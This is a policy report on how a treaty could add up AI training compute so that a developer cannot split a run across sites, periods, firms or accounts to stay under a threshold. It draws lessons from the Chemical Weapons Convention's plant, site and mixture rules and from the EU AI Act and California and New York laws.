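# Rules for adding up AI training compute so that a run cannot be split below a treaty threshold

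## Training compute, thresholds and the ways a run can be divided

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model once the computation used to train it passes a set figure. Above that figure, a developer may have to report or test the model, or may be barred from training it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first such threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a US law journal. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the European Union and two American states now have thresholds in law, and proposals for an international treaty include them too.

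A developer can split the training of a large model across several data centres, periods of time or company names. If the authorities compare each piece with the threshold separately, a run far above the limit passes as several runs below it. An aggregation rule specifies which amounts to add together before making the comparison. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced this problem when they had to decide how to treat chemicals in mixtures and several plants on one site.

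### Counting the operations

A modern AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In a training run, a program feeds data to the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the data is mostly text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). The first stage, pre-training, uses a large and varied body of text. Later stages, called post-training, refine the model.

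Training compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The law journal article compares the operations in a training run to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

The usual estimate for a language model is

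C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. Two and four make six, for every parameter and every token.

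Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (5×10^11) × 10^13 = 3×10^25 FLOP, which is three times a hypothetical treaty threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the developer divides the tokens into four equal lots of 2.5 trillion, each lot accounts for only 7.5×10^24 FLOP, a quarter below the threshold. If each lot continues the training of the same model, the developer still ends up with a 500-billion-parameter model trained on all 10 trillion tokens, using the same total compute.

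The formula is an estimate, and a treaty that relied on it would have to define N, because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters per token, the right N would be 50 billion and the total would be 3×10^24 FLOP, under the threshold without any splitting. The formula also leaves out some computation, such as relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which takes more work as the passage gets longer.

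Rules for adding up compute also need to specify how to count operations at different precisions, because chips can process 16-bit numbers or, faster and less exactly, 8-bit numbers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot lower its count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

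An inspector who knows nothing about the model can still calculate a run's compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the peak rate of each chip, the share of that rate achieved and the duration. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the Nvidia AI chips that serve as a common yardstick, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP with 8-bit numbers at half their peak rate. At that pace, the run of 3×10^25 FLOP takes about 350,000 chip-days, or 35 days on 10,000 H100s.

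### Limits on totals and limits on chips

The threshold in the example limits total compute. Another kind limits how much chip capacity anyone may gather in one cluster without declaring it. This capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each being the quantity of chips that matches the computing rate of one H100.

Total training compute is a better guide than a chip count to what a model might be able to do, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But the total is hard to see from outside, so the authorities learn it from the developer's records, a cloud provider's bills, or monitoring the chips at work. Inspectors can count chips, provided they can find them. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They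 expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips. A chip count also doesn't show whether a cluster spent the year answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model.

A treaty may need both limits because a limit on totals governs the large, declared data centres, while a limit on undeclared capacity makes it slow to break the first limit anywhere else. On the assumptions above, a developer with 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, twenty years to reach 10^25 and sixty years to complete the 3×10^25 run.

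This protection holds only while the small clusters stay separate. If a hundred clusters of 16 chips could work together without loss, they would cut the two years to about a week. Real clusters would lose some efficiency in coordinating, but would still finish much sooner than one cluster alone. A capacity limit therefore needs its own aggregation rule, and the MIRI draft forbids states from breaking up clusters to escape registration.

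### The thresholds in force and in draft

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives August 2025 as the start of these requirements.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure. The Senate's earlier version also included a test based on the cost of the compute, which the amendment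 removed. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Instrument | Status | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; more duties for large developers |
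| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | Much the same as in California |
| MIRI draft agreement | Proposal | Above 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| | | Above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | Prohibition |
| | | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and siting in a monitored facility |

The run of 3×10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold, below both American ones, and 30 times the limit above which the MIRI draft bans training. If the run is split into four equal parts, each part counted separately is below the European threshold but still 7.5 times the MIRI limit. To get below that draft's monitoring threshold, a developer would have to split the run into 3,000 parts.

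A low reporting threshold beneath a higher prohibition threshold makes splitting a run laborious, but it also means more paperwork for more developers. The law journal article mentions a related proposal to monitor compute use below a threshold to catch attempts to evade it. However, a regulator who receives four notices of 7.5×10^24 FLOP each still needs a legal ground for treating them as one run.

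Existing laws provide a partial basis for adding training runs together. The European threshold applies to cumulative compute. California and New York count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. Both states also define "affiliate", but only to add up the revenue of related companies, not their compute.

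### Four directions of splitting

The law journal article says one strength of compute thresholds is that they are hard to circumvent, because a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model. That reasoning doesn't apply to splitting a run, which leaves the total compute unchanged. The article does concede that companies might find creative ways of accounting for the compute they use. The run of 350,000 chip-days shows how little a developer has to change to split a run.

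One way to divide a training run is to spread it across several sites. Four sites with 2,500 H100s each can train a model together for 35 days, exchanging parameter updates as they go. Ordinary training needs these exchanges almost constantly and over very fast connections, which favours a single site. Low-communication training makes it easier to use several sites, because separate groups of chips work alone for many steps between exchanges.

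The developer can also divide the run into separate periods. For example, one site with 10,000 H100s could train for four periods of just under nine days each, saving the weights after each period and resuming from them in the next. The total compute is the same whether the pauses last a weekend or a year.

A run can also be divided among legal persons. If a parent company, two subsidiaries and a partner firm each do a quarter of the training and pass the weights on, no company records more than 7.5×10^24 FLOP of its own. Finally, a run can be divided among customer accounts. A developer that rents its chips can spread the work over four accounts, perhaps with four cloud providers, each of which knows only the chip-hours it sold. Accounts and legal persons need not match, since one firm may hold many accounts and several firms may share one.

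A run can be split in more than one direction at once, and a rule that covers only one direction can then fail. If two affiliated firms share the run equally and each uses two sites, an inspector who adds up compute across sites, but only within each firm, gets two totals of 1.5×10^25 FLOP, both over the limit. If four affiliated firms share it equally, again with two sites each, the same inspector gets four totals of 7.5×10^24 FLOP, all under the limit, and finds no violation.

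A developer may divide a run without meaning to evade a threshold. It may use several sites because no single one has enough electricity, or work with a partner because neither can pay for the whole run. In this report, "splitting" means dividing a run for any reason, and "structuring" means splitting it to stay under a threshold. The second term comes from money-laundering law, where it means breaking up a large cash deposit to avoid a bank's report. Whether a developer was structuring matters for penalties, but it is a poor basis for deciding which compute to add together, since the finished model is the same either way and intent is hard to prove.

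### What an aggregation rule has to settle

The treaty's drafters must first decide which operations count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of many models, describes the standard method as adding pre-training and post-training compute. This method leaves out, among other things, the compute a second model uses to write training text for the first, which the EU AI Act includes. If a developer uses 9×10^24 FLOP for training and 2×10^24 to produce the text, the model exceeds a threshold of 10^25 only if the compute for producing the text counts.

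The linking test then determines whether two amounts of compute belong together. They might be linked because they went into the same weights, because the same company controlled them, or because they were used at the same site. This is the hard part, because four quarters of one run look much like four ordinary models. Scher and colleagues put the well-known models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B at about 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP, so the size of a declared run of 7.5×10^24 FLOP would not attract attention. The drafters also cannot link everything a company does, because a laboratory that trains ten unrelated models at 2×10^24 FLOP each has used 2×10^25 FLOP in total, even though none of its models comes near the limit.

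Inspectors will also have more models to check. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A European-style threshold catches these models without any aggregation. Inspectors have to apply a linking test to the much larger number of models below the threshold, which is a reason to choose a test they can run on records they already hold.

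Whether a model crosses the threshold can also depend on how its compute is summed. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8×10^24 FLOP and then makes two different successors from it, using another 3×10^24 FLOP for each. If the base model's compute counts in full towards both, each successor totals 1.1×10^25 FLOP and is over the threshold. If it is split equally between them, each totals 7×10^24 FLOP and is under the threshold. The second method undercounts, because each successor contains all of the base training.

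The drafters also have to choose a look-back window, the past period over which compute is added up, and perhaps a de minimis rule that ignores very small contributions. Such a rule spares inspectors much trivial work, but it needs a cap on the total compute it ignores, say 5 per cent of the threshold. Without a cap, a treaty that ignored every contribution below 10^23 FLOP would let a developer split the run of 3×10^25 FLOP into slightly more than 300 pieces, none of which would count.

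## What the Chemical Weapons Convention adds together, and what it leaves out

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force in April 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, to check that member states comply. Many chemicals that can become weapons also have peaceful uses, so the treaty lists the most worrying ones in three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Schedule 2 lies in between. Part A lists three toxic chemicals (amiton, PFIB and BZ), and Part B lists precursors, the ingredients for making toxic chemicals. Lighter rules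 cover most other carbon compounds, which the treaty calls unscheduled discrete organic chemicals.

Companies report to their own government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW. Whether a company must report depends on weight thresholds and on which quantities are added together.

### Units, plants and plant sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part I* defines three sizes of installation. A unit is the combination of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical, such as a reaction vessel and its fittings. A plant is a "relatively self-contained area, structure or building" containing one or more units. A plant site is one or more plants integrated locally "under one operational control", along with shared infrastructure such as offices, utilities, laboratories and warehouses.

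Plants therefore belong to one plant site only if they are in the same place and have the same operator, who need not be the owner. A company that runs factories in two different towns has two plant sites. Two neighbouring factories with different operators are also two plant sites. If a plant and its site have different operators, the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for governments, says the government should explain why it has not declared the plant as part of a separate site.

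The distinction between a unit and a plant causes more trouble. The OPCW reports that confusion over the number of plants is one of the most common problems in declarations of unscheduled organic chemicals. It advises treating a building with several sets of equipment as one plant with several units, though a plant can also consist of several connected buildings. How plants are counted can determine whether a threshold applies. For example, a building might have three production lines that each make 15 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year. If the building counts as one plant, it makes 45 tonnes and exceeds the 30-tonne threshold for declaration, but if each line counts as a plant, none of them does.

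### What counts at the plant and what counts at the site

A government has to declare a plant site when production exceeds the amounts below. For Schedule 2 chemicals, processing and consumption also count, but each is compared with the threshold separately.

| Chemicals | Threshold for declaration | Level at which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, Part A: BZ | 1 kg | Any one plant |
| Schedule 2, Part A: amiton, PFIB | 100 kg | Any one plant |
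| Schedule 2, Part B | 1 tonne of one chemical | Any one plant |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes of one chemical | Any one plant |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical | Any one plant |
| All unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total | Whole plant site |

The "any one plant" entries depend on how one reads the treaty. For Schedule 3 chemicals, Part VIII of the Convention's *Verification Annex* requires a declaration for sites that comprise "one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes of a chemical. This wording could mean either that a single plant produced more than 30 tonnes or that the plants produced more than that combined.

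The surrounding text suggests that the 30-tonne threshold applies to each plant separately. A declaration must give the name, location and activities of each plant on the site that meets the threshold, which implies that a plant can meet it alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part IX* uses the same phrase for organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, calls the plants "PSF-plants", and requires the government to state how many there are. The OPCW defines a PSF-plant as a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in the previous year.

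The OPCW's handbook mostly repeats the treaty's wording on Schedule 3, so it doesn't settle the matter. American practice is explicit, but only about Schedule 2. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, a declaration is due if "at least one plant" on the site exceeds the threshold. The bureau's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023) likewise add up the Schedule 2 chemical made, processed or consumed at a single plant. For exports and imports, the bureau applies the threshold to the entire site instead. The treaty uses the same construction for both schedules, so it would be odd if it meant something different for Schedule 3.

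Inspections at Schedule 3 sites depend on a larger total. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for them at declared sites that made more than 200 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical "aggregate". The combination of a plant threshold for declaration and a site threshold for inspection has strange results:

| Plants on one site, all making the same chemical | Site total | Declaration due? | Open to routine inspection? |
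|---|---|---|---|
| 3 plants at 29 tonnes | 87 tonnes | No | No |
| 7 plants at 29 tonnes | 203 tonnes | No | No |
| 3 plants at 60 tonnes | 180 tonnes | Yes | No |
| 3 plants at 70 tonnes | 210 tonnes | Yes | Yes |

The site with seven small plants makes more than the 200-tonne inspection threshold, but it isn't a declared site, so the threshold doesn't apply to it. If one of the plants raises its output from 29 to 31 tonnes, the government has to declare the site, and the OPCW's form then covers all 205 tonnes made there.

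For unscheduled organic chemicals, the site total limits this gap. Three plants on one site that each make 29 tonnes of a chemical containing fluorine also stay below their plant threshold. But their output counts towards the site's 200-tonne threshold for all unscheduled organic chemicals, so a site with seven such plants would need a declaration. Schedule 3 has no such site total, although its chemicals are more dangerous. A factory that makes them may still be on the OPCW's list because of its other products, and any member state can request a challenge inspection of any facility, declared or not.

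An operator can also stay below the inspection threshold by selling part of a site, because the plants in a site must be under "one operational control". Suppose the operator of the 210-tonne site sells one of its three plants, and the buyer runs it independently. There are now two plant sites, one making 140 tonnes and the other 70. The same equipment still makes 210 tonnes, and the government must declare both sites, but neither is open to routine inspection under the Schedule 3 rules. The OPCW recommends that a site keep its identifying code when its owner changes, and that governments explain any change of code after a merger or demerger. This information can show the OPCW that a site has been split, but the rules give it no power to add the new sites' output together.

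Crossing the inspection threshold does not guarantee a visit. The OPCW picks sites at random, with some weighting, and the Chemical Weapons Convention caps the combined number of inspections each state can receive at Schedule 3 and unscheduled organic chemical sites. The annual cap is three plus 5 per cent of the state's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year.

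### Past years, forecasts and national totals

Under Schedule 2, a site must be declared if any of its plants exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company preparing its declaration for 2024 reviews 2022, 2023 and 2024 to see whether it has to file, and then reports figures only for 2024.

This window keeps a plant under review after a year above the threshold, but it doesn't add the years together. A plant that makes 1.1 tonnes of a Part B chemical once and then stops has to be included in the review for that year and the two after it. A plant that makes 0.9 tonnes in each of three years has made 2.7 tonnes without crossing the 1-tonne threshold. Production only weeks apart can also be counted separately, since 0.9 tonnes made in December and 0.9 made in January fall into different years and both stay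 below the threshold. For Schedule 3 and the unscheduled chemicals, only the previous year counts.

At least 60 days before each year begins, governments also have to declare what Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants expect to make that year. If a plant later decides to start making a chemical above the threshold, the declaration is due five days before production starts. The operator therefore has to state a plan before anyone knows what the plant will actually make. Many governments miss the five-day deadline, and the OPCW often learns of the additional activity from the next annual declaration or during an inspection.

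A missing declaration is hard to interpret. If a site made 35 tonnes last year and its government submits no declaration for it this year, production may have fallen below 30 tonnes, or an official may have forgotten to file one. The OPCW therefore recommends that governments list the sites that have dropped below the threshold. This list would also help reveal an operator who had moved part of the production elsewhere.

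Each year a government also reports how much of each Schedule 3 chemical the whole country produced, imported and exported. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it also reports how much the country processed and consumed. The 87 tonnes from the three small plants belong in the national production figure even though their site needs no declaration. But that figure is not broken down by company, so 87 tonnes without a declared site would stand out in a country with no other producer and would go unnoticed in one that makes 50,000 tonnes.

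The accuracy of the national figure also depends on how the government collects the data. The OPCW lets each state choose its method and notes that members have not agreed on guidelines for national production data on Schedule 3 chemicals. It can compare two governments' trade records for the same shipments, but these often disagree. Some discrepancies have simple causes, such as a cargo that leaves one country in December and reaches another in January. Others arise because some countries lack laws that let officials collect the data, or because the two governments use different rules for mixtures.

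### A chemical that passes through several steps

Factories often make one chemical in order to turn it into another. Whether both count toward the 200-tonne total of unscheduled organic chemicals depends on where the steps take place. If a single plant carries out the whole process, only the final product counts or, if that does not qualify, the last intermediate that does. If one plant makes the intermediate and another plant on the site uses it, both chemicals count, the OPCW explains.

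Suppose a site makes 120 tonnes of an intermediate and turns it into 110 tonnes of product. If one plant does both steps, only the 110 tonnes count, and the site needs no declaration. If the steps are done in two plants, the total is 230 tonnes, which is over the threshold. Dividing the work between plants raises the total under this rule because the threshold applies to the whole site. The Schedule 3 threshold applies to each plant separately, so dividing production between plants can leave it undeclared.

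In some processes, a plant recovers part of a Schedule 2 chemical and feeds it in again. The operator counts the initial amount plus whatever it adds during the year to replace losses. A plant that starts with 800 kg and adds 150 kg has consumed 950 kg, just below the threshold for a Part B chemical, even if the material has gone through the process ten times. Under a 2004 decision, intermediates that never leave the production line count as production if they are stable enough for the operator to isolate, even though nobody does so in normal operation. Since nobody measures such an intermediate directly, the operator of a Schedule 2 plant may calculate the amount from theory.

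The exemption for explosives and hydrocarbons applies only to a whole site. A site that makes 300 tonnes of hydrocarbons and nothing else is exempt. If it also makes one tonne of another unscheduled organic chemical, the hydrocarbons count as well, and the site must be declared because its total is 301 tonnes. An operator can't avoid this by making the explosives or hydrocarbons in a separate plant on the same site.

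### Mixtures

For mixtures with a low concentration of a chemical, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a principle instead of a number. A mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 3 chemical generally needs no declaration unless the "ease of recovery" of the chemical and its total weight pose a risk to the treaty's purpose. Schedule 2 has the same test. It makes sense to consider ease of recovery as well as weight, because a tonne of a chemical is much harder to extract from a very dilute solution than from a strong one.

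The negotiators left the numbers to the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of the treaty's members. Under the OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999), a declaration is due only if the amount of the chemical exceeds the ordinary threshold and its concentration exceeds a separate limit. The amount is the weight of the chemical itself, so 100 tonnes of a mixture containing 40 per cent triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, count as 40 tonnes.

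The concentration limit for Schedule 3 and for Part B of Schedule 2 came a year later. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000) exempt mixtures with 30 per cent or less of the chemical and set January 2002 as the target date for bringing national laws into line.

Two examples from the Bureau of Industry and Security show how the concentration limit excludes amounts from the total for thiodiglycol, a Part B chemical with a threshold of 1 tonne. In the first, a plant makes 800 kg in pure form and another 300 kg in a mixture with a concentration of 32 per cent. The total is 1,100 kg, so the plant site needs a declaration. In the second, a plant handles the same two quantities, but the mixture has a concentration of 25 per cent. The 300 kg in the mixture are not counted, so the total is 800 kg and no declaration is needed.

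The 30 per cent rule's weakness is its lack of an upper limit on weight. A thousand tonnes of a mixture containing 29 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical holds 290 tonnes of that chemical, almost ten times the declaration threshold, but is still exempt. The treaty's test includes ease of recovery and total weight, but this rule exempts any mixture of 30 per cent or less based on concentration alone.

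Members adopted a tighter rule for Part A of Schedule 2. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009) exempt mixtures containing 1 per cent or less of the chemical. Mixtures containing more than 1 and up to 10 per cent are exempt only if the annual amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold, which is ten times the declaration threshold, or 10 kg for BZ and 1 tonne for amiton and PFIB.

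If a plant produces a mixture containing 8 per cent PFIB, 12 tonnes of it hold 960 kg of PFIB and are exempt, but 13 tonnes hold 1,040 kg and are not exempt. The operator could regain the exemption by diluting the 13 tonnes to 1 per cent, but would then have to store 104 tonnes of liquid. Anyone who wanted the PFIB would have to extract it from all 104 tonnes, which is the reasoning behind "ease of recovery". Below 1 per cent, the 2009 rule sets no cap on weight, so 1,000 tonnes at 0.9 per cent need no declaration, although they contain 9 tonnes of PFIB.

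### Why agreement took until 2009, and what came after

The commission that prepared for the treaty's entry into force had already listed low concentrations as an unresolved issue. In 1998 the OPCW's Director-General reported that governments were applying different national rules. When the Conference adopted the 30 per cent limit in May 2000, it asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to study Part A of Schedule 2 so that members could decide at their next session. The board gave its technical views in February 2001. Seven years later, a review conference noted "with concern" that the question was still open, and the decision followed in December 2009.

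The decisions do not record which states held out or why. They mention the economic and administrative consequences for member states, and the 1999 decision also mentions the affected industries. Two facts in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule may explain the difficulty. PFIB is a waste product of making fluoromonomers, so a low limit affects factories that make a listed chemical unintentionally. And in October 1998 the US Congress passed a law that forbids routine reporting or inspection for mixtures with less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical, so a limit of 1 per cent was bound to conflict with it.

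The conflict persists. Until July 2023 American companies counted a Part A chemical in a mixture only at concentrations of 30 per cent or more. The bureau then lowered the limit to 10 per cent, which was as far as the law of 1998 allowed. The same mixture can therefore have a different status under the OPCW's guidelines and under American rules:

| Mixture with PFIB | PFIB in it | OPCW guidelines | US rules before July 2023 | US rules since July 2023 |
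|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tonnes at 8% | 960 kg | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 13 tonnes at 8% | 1,040 kg | Declaration | Exempt | Exempt |
| 13 tonnes at 20% | 2,600 kg | Declaration | Exempt | Declaration |

The United States took more than thirteen years to carry out part of a two-line rule, though the practical difference may be small. The bureau expected the change to create few, if any, new reports because the three chemicals have very limited commercial uses.

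Other members have also been slow to carry out the 2009 decision. A review conference in 2013 called for fuller implementation. In July 2025 the OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* asked governments that had not yet reported carrying it out whether they had done so, whether they expected to in 2026, and what was preventing them. Until every government applies the same limits, the same quantity of a chemical can be declarable in one country and exempt in another, and a company with plants in both can choose where to make it. Drafters of a treaty on computation would avoid some of this by agreeing on the numbers before the treaty enters into force and writing them into its text.

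### What carries over to computation

The most useful lesson is that a treaty must specify the level at which it adds amounts together, such as the plant or the plant site. A treaty that copied the Schedule 3 wording, with clusters of chips in place of plants, would not cover four clusters on one campus that each perform 7.5×10^24 FLOP of the same run. Under the wording for unscheduled organic chemicals, an inspector would add the four and get the full 3×10^25 FLOP. Neither wording would help if the clusters were in four different towns, because the definition of a plant site requires plants to be in one place.

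Such gaps matter less in the Chemical Weapons Convention than they would in a treaty on compute. The Convention's thresholds only determine who files declarations and who may receive routine inspections. Making a chemical weapon is illegal in any amount, so a factory that stays below 30 tonnes avoids some paperwork but is still banned from making weapons. If a treaty prohibits training only above a certain amount of compute, a developer who splits a run and avoids having the parts added together escapes the prohibition itself.

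The reasoning behind the mixture rules also applies only partly to compute. Mixtures with a low concentration of a chemical are exempt because dilution makes the chemical harder to use. Splitting a training run into short periods does not make the model harder to use, because each period starts from the weights the previous one produced. A de minimis rule for compute would therefore need a different justification, though it could borrow the cap that the OPCW adopted in 2009. Annual totals are also a poor model, because a new calendar year does not remove last year's training from a model. The look-back window for compute therefore has to add up training across years, which the Schedule 2 window does not do.

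The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to take samples at chemical plants and analyse them for undeclared scheduled chemicals. This gives them an advantage that inspectors of data centres would lack, because a chemical can leave traces in pipes, vessels and waste after production has ended. Samples give little information about how many tonnes a plant made, so inspectors still rely mainly on records for quantities.

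A finished training run leaves no residue that shows how much compute it used. It leaves a file of weights, but the size of that file depends on the number of parameters, not the number of training tokens. The 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up the same disk space a quarter of the way through training, at 7.5×10^24 FLOP, as it does at the end, at 3×10^25. Tests of the model's abilities might suggest which figure is closer to the truth, but to establish it an inspector needs records made while the chips were running.

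## Deciding which computation counts towards one model

A data centre's records may list every operation its chips performed without showing which model each one was for. The same chips may pre-train one model, generate training text for another, run unsuccessful experiments and process customers' queries. A treaty therefore has to define which of this work counts towards a model's total.

### Existing definitions

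Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training. Under Recital 111, part of the law's preamble, this includes computation for work intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

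The European Commission generally expects developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 8×10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04×10^25. That is tolerable when the threshold only triggers safety duties, but a treaty that bans training above a threshold should apply the limit to the top of the margin.

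The counting rules do not seem to have changed since 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, refers to guidelines issued in 2026, but it gives two different dates for them and describes no new way of counting.

California's SB 53 adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run. It doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or merging, though a court might regard some of these as material modifications. It is also unclear whether the developer must have done the original run itself.

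Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a much broader definition that counts all the money and compute a developer uses on a project, including for work that proved unnecessary. They would exempt free public resources and work that only reduces risks to society, and would require an itemised report that an auditor can check. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can replace human-written data, which costs money but uses no compute, with machine-written data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. Their other principles are to allow reasonable estimates and to update the thresholds and standards regularly.

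### Training the model's own weights

All these definitions count **pre-training**, but they differ on how to treat recalculated results. To save memory, a training program can discard intermediate results and calculate them again when it adjusts the parameters. If it repeats the entire forward pass, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. A run of 9×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula then takes 1.2×10^25 FLOP on the chips.

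The European Commission leaves this recomputation out, as did an earlier guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Casper and colleagues regard the exclusion as a loophole. There is a case for leaving the repeated calculations out, because they don't improve the model. But an inspector who measures chip activity will get a total that includes them, 1.2×10^25. A sensible compromise is to count everything the chips did, minus any recomputation the developer can document.

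**Continued training by another firm** should count in full, because it has the same effect on the weights whoever does it. The European Commission treats all later development by the original provider as part of the same model. When another firm modifies the model, that firm normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If one firm trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and an unrelated firm adds 2.5×10^24, the total is 1.05×10^25. But the addition is only 31 per cent of the original, so neither firm would normally have to report a model above the threshold. A treaty needs to add the two amounts, whichever firm bears the duty.

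**Fine-tuning** is a harder case because it is so common. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They also note that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. They therefore propose counting it only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether the developer does it all at once or in instalments.

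They derive the 15 per cent from Chinchilla, a study of how a language model's error falls as its training compute grows. The error varied by about 1 per cent from run to run, so they take a fall of 2 per cent as the smallest improvement that is clearly real. In their version of the Chinchilla relationship, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The compute must then grow by a factor of

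0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

This calculation estimates how extra pre-training compute affects a model's general error. Fine-tuning uses selected data and can have a much larger effect on particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a case in which further training with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute greatly improved performance on some tasks. Their figure for typical fine-tuning also comes from a 2023 paper, published before developers began to train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

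The exemption is also too generous for a treaty. A developer could train a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and fine-tune it with another 14 per cent of that amount, bringing the total to 1.03×10^25 FLOP, and the fine-tuning wouldn't count. It is better to count all fine-tuning and exempt small amounts under a separate rule with a cap.

There is an argument for exempting fine-tuning that makes a model safer, for example by teaching it to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt it if the developer can show that it doesn't also make the model more capable. That is difficult to show, and if safety training needs as little compute as most fine-tuning, counting it will rarely matter. Tests of a finished model, by contrast, don't change its weights, so a treaty can leave them out, as the European Commission does.

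**Reinforcement learning** should count too, including the attempts that the developer discards. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on only one in ten generated tokens, each token used for training accounts for 26 operations per parameter, 20 to generate all ten tokens and six to train on the one.

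Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters has already used 8×10^24 FLOP, and the developer then applies reinforcement learning to 200 billion tokens selected this way. Counting only the weight updates adds 6×10^23 FLOP, for a total of 8.6×10^24. Counting both the updates and the generation adds 2.6×10^24, for a total of 1.06×10^25.

The scores may come from a second model, called a reward model. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train it, but a treaty should include that compute because the scores shape the main model much as training data does. If the reward model started as a copy of the same base model, only the compute for its additional training needs to be added.

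### Learning from another model's output

**Synthetic data** is text or other material that a model produces for training. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including compute spent on data that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer could not have selected those 10 without generating the other 90.

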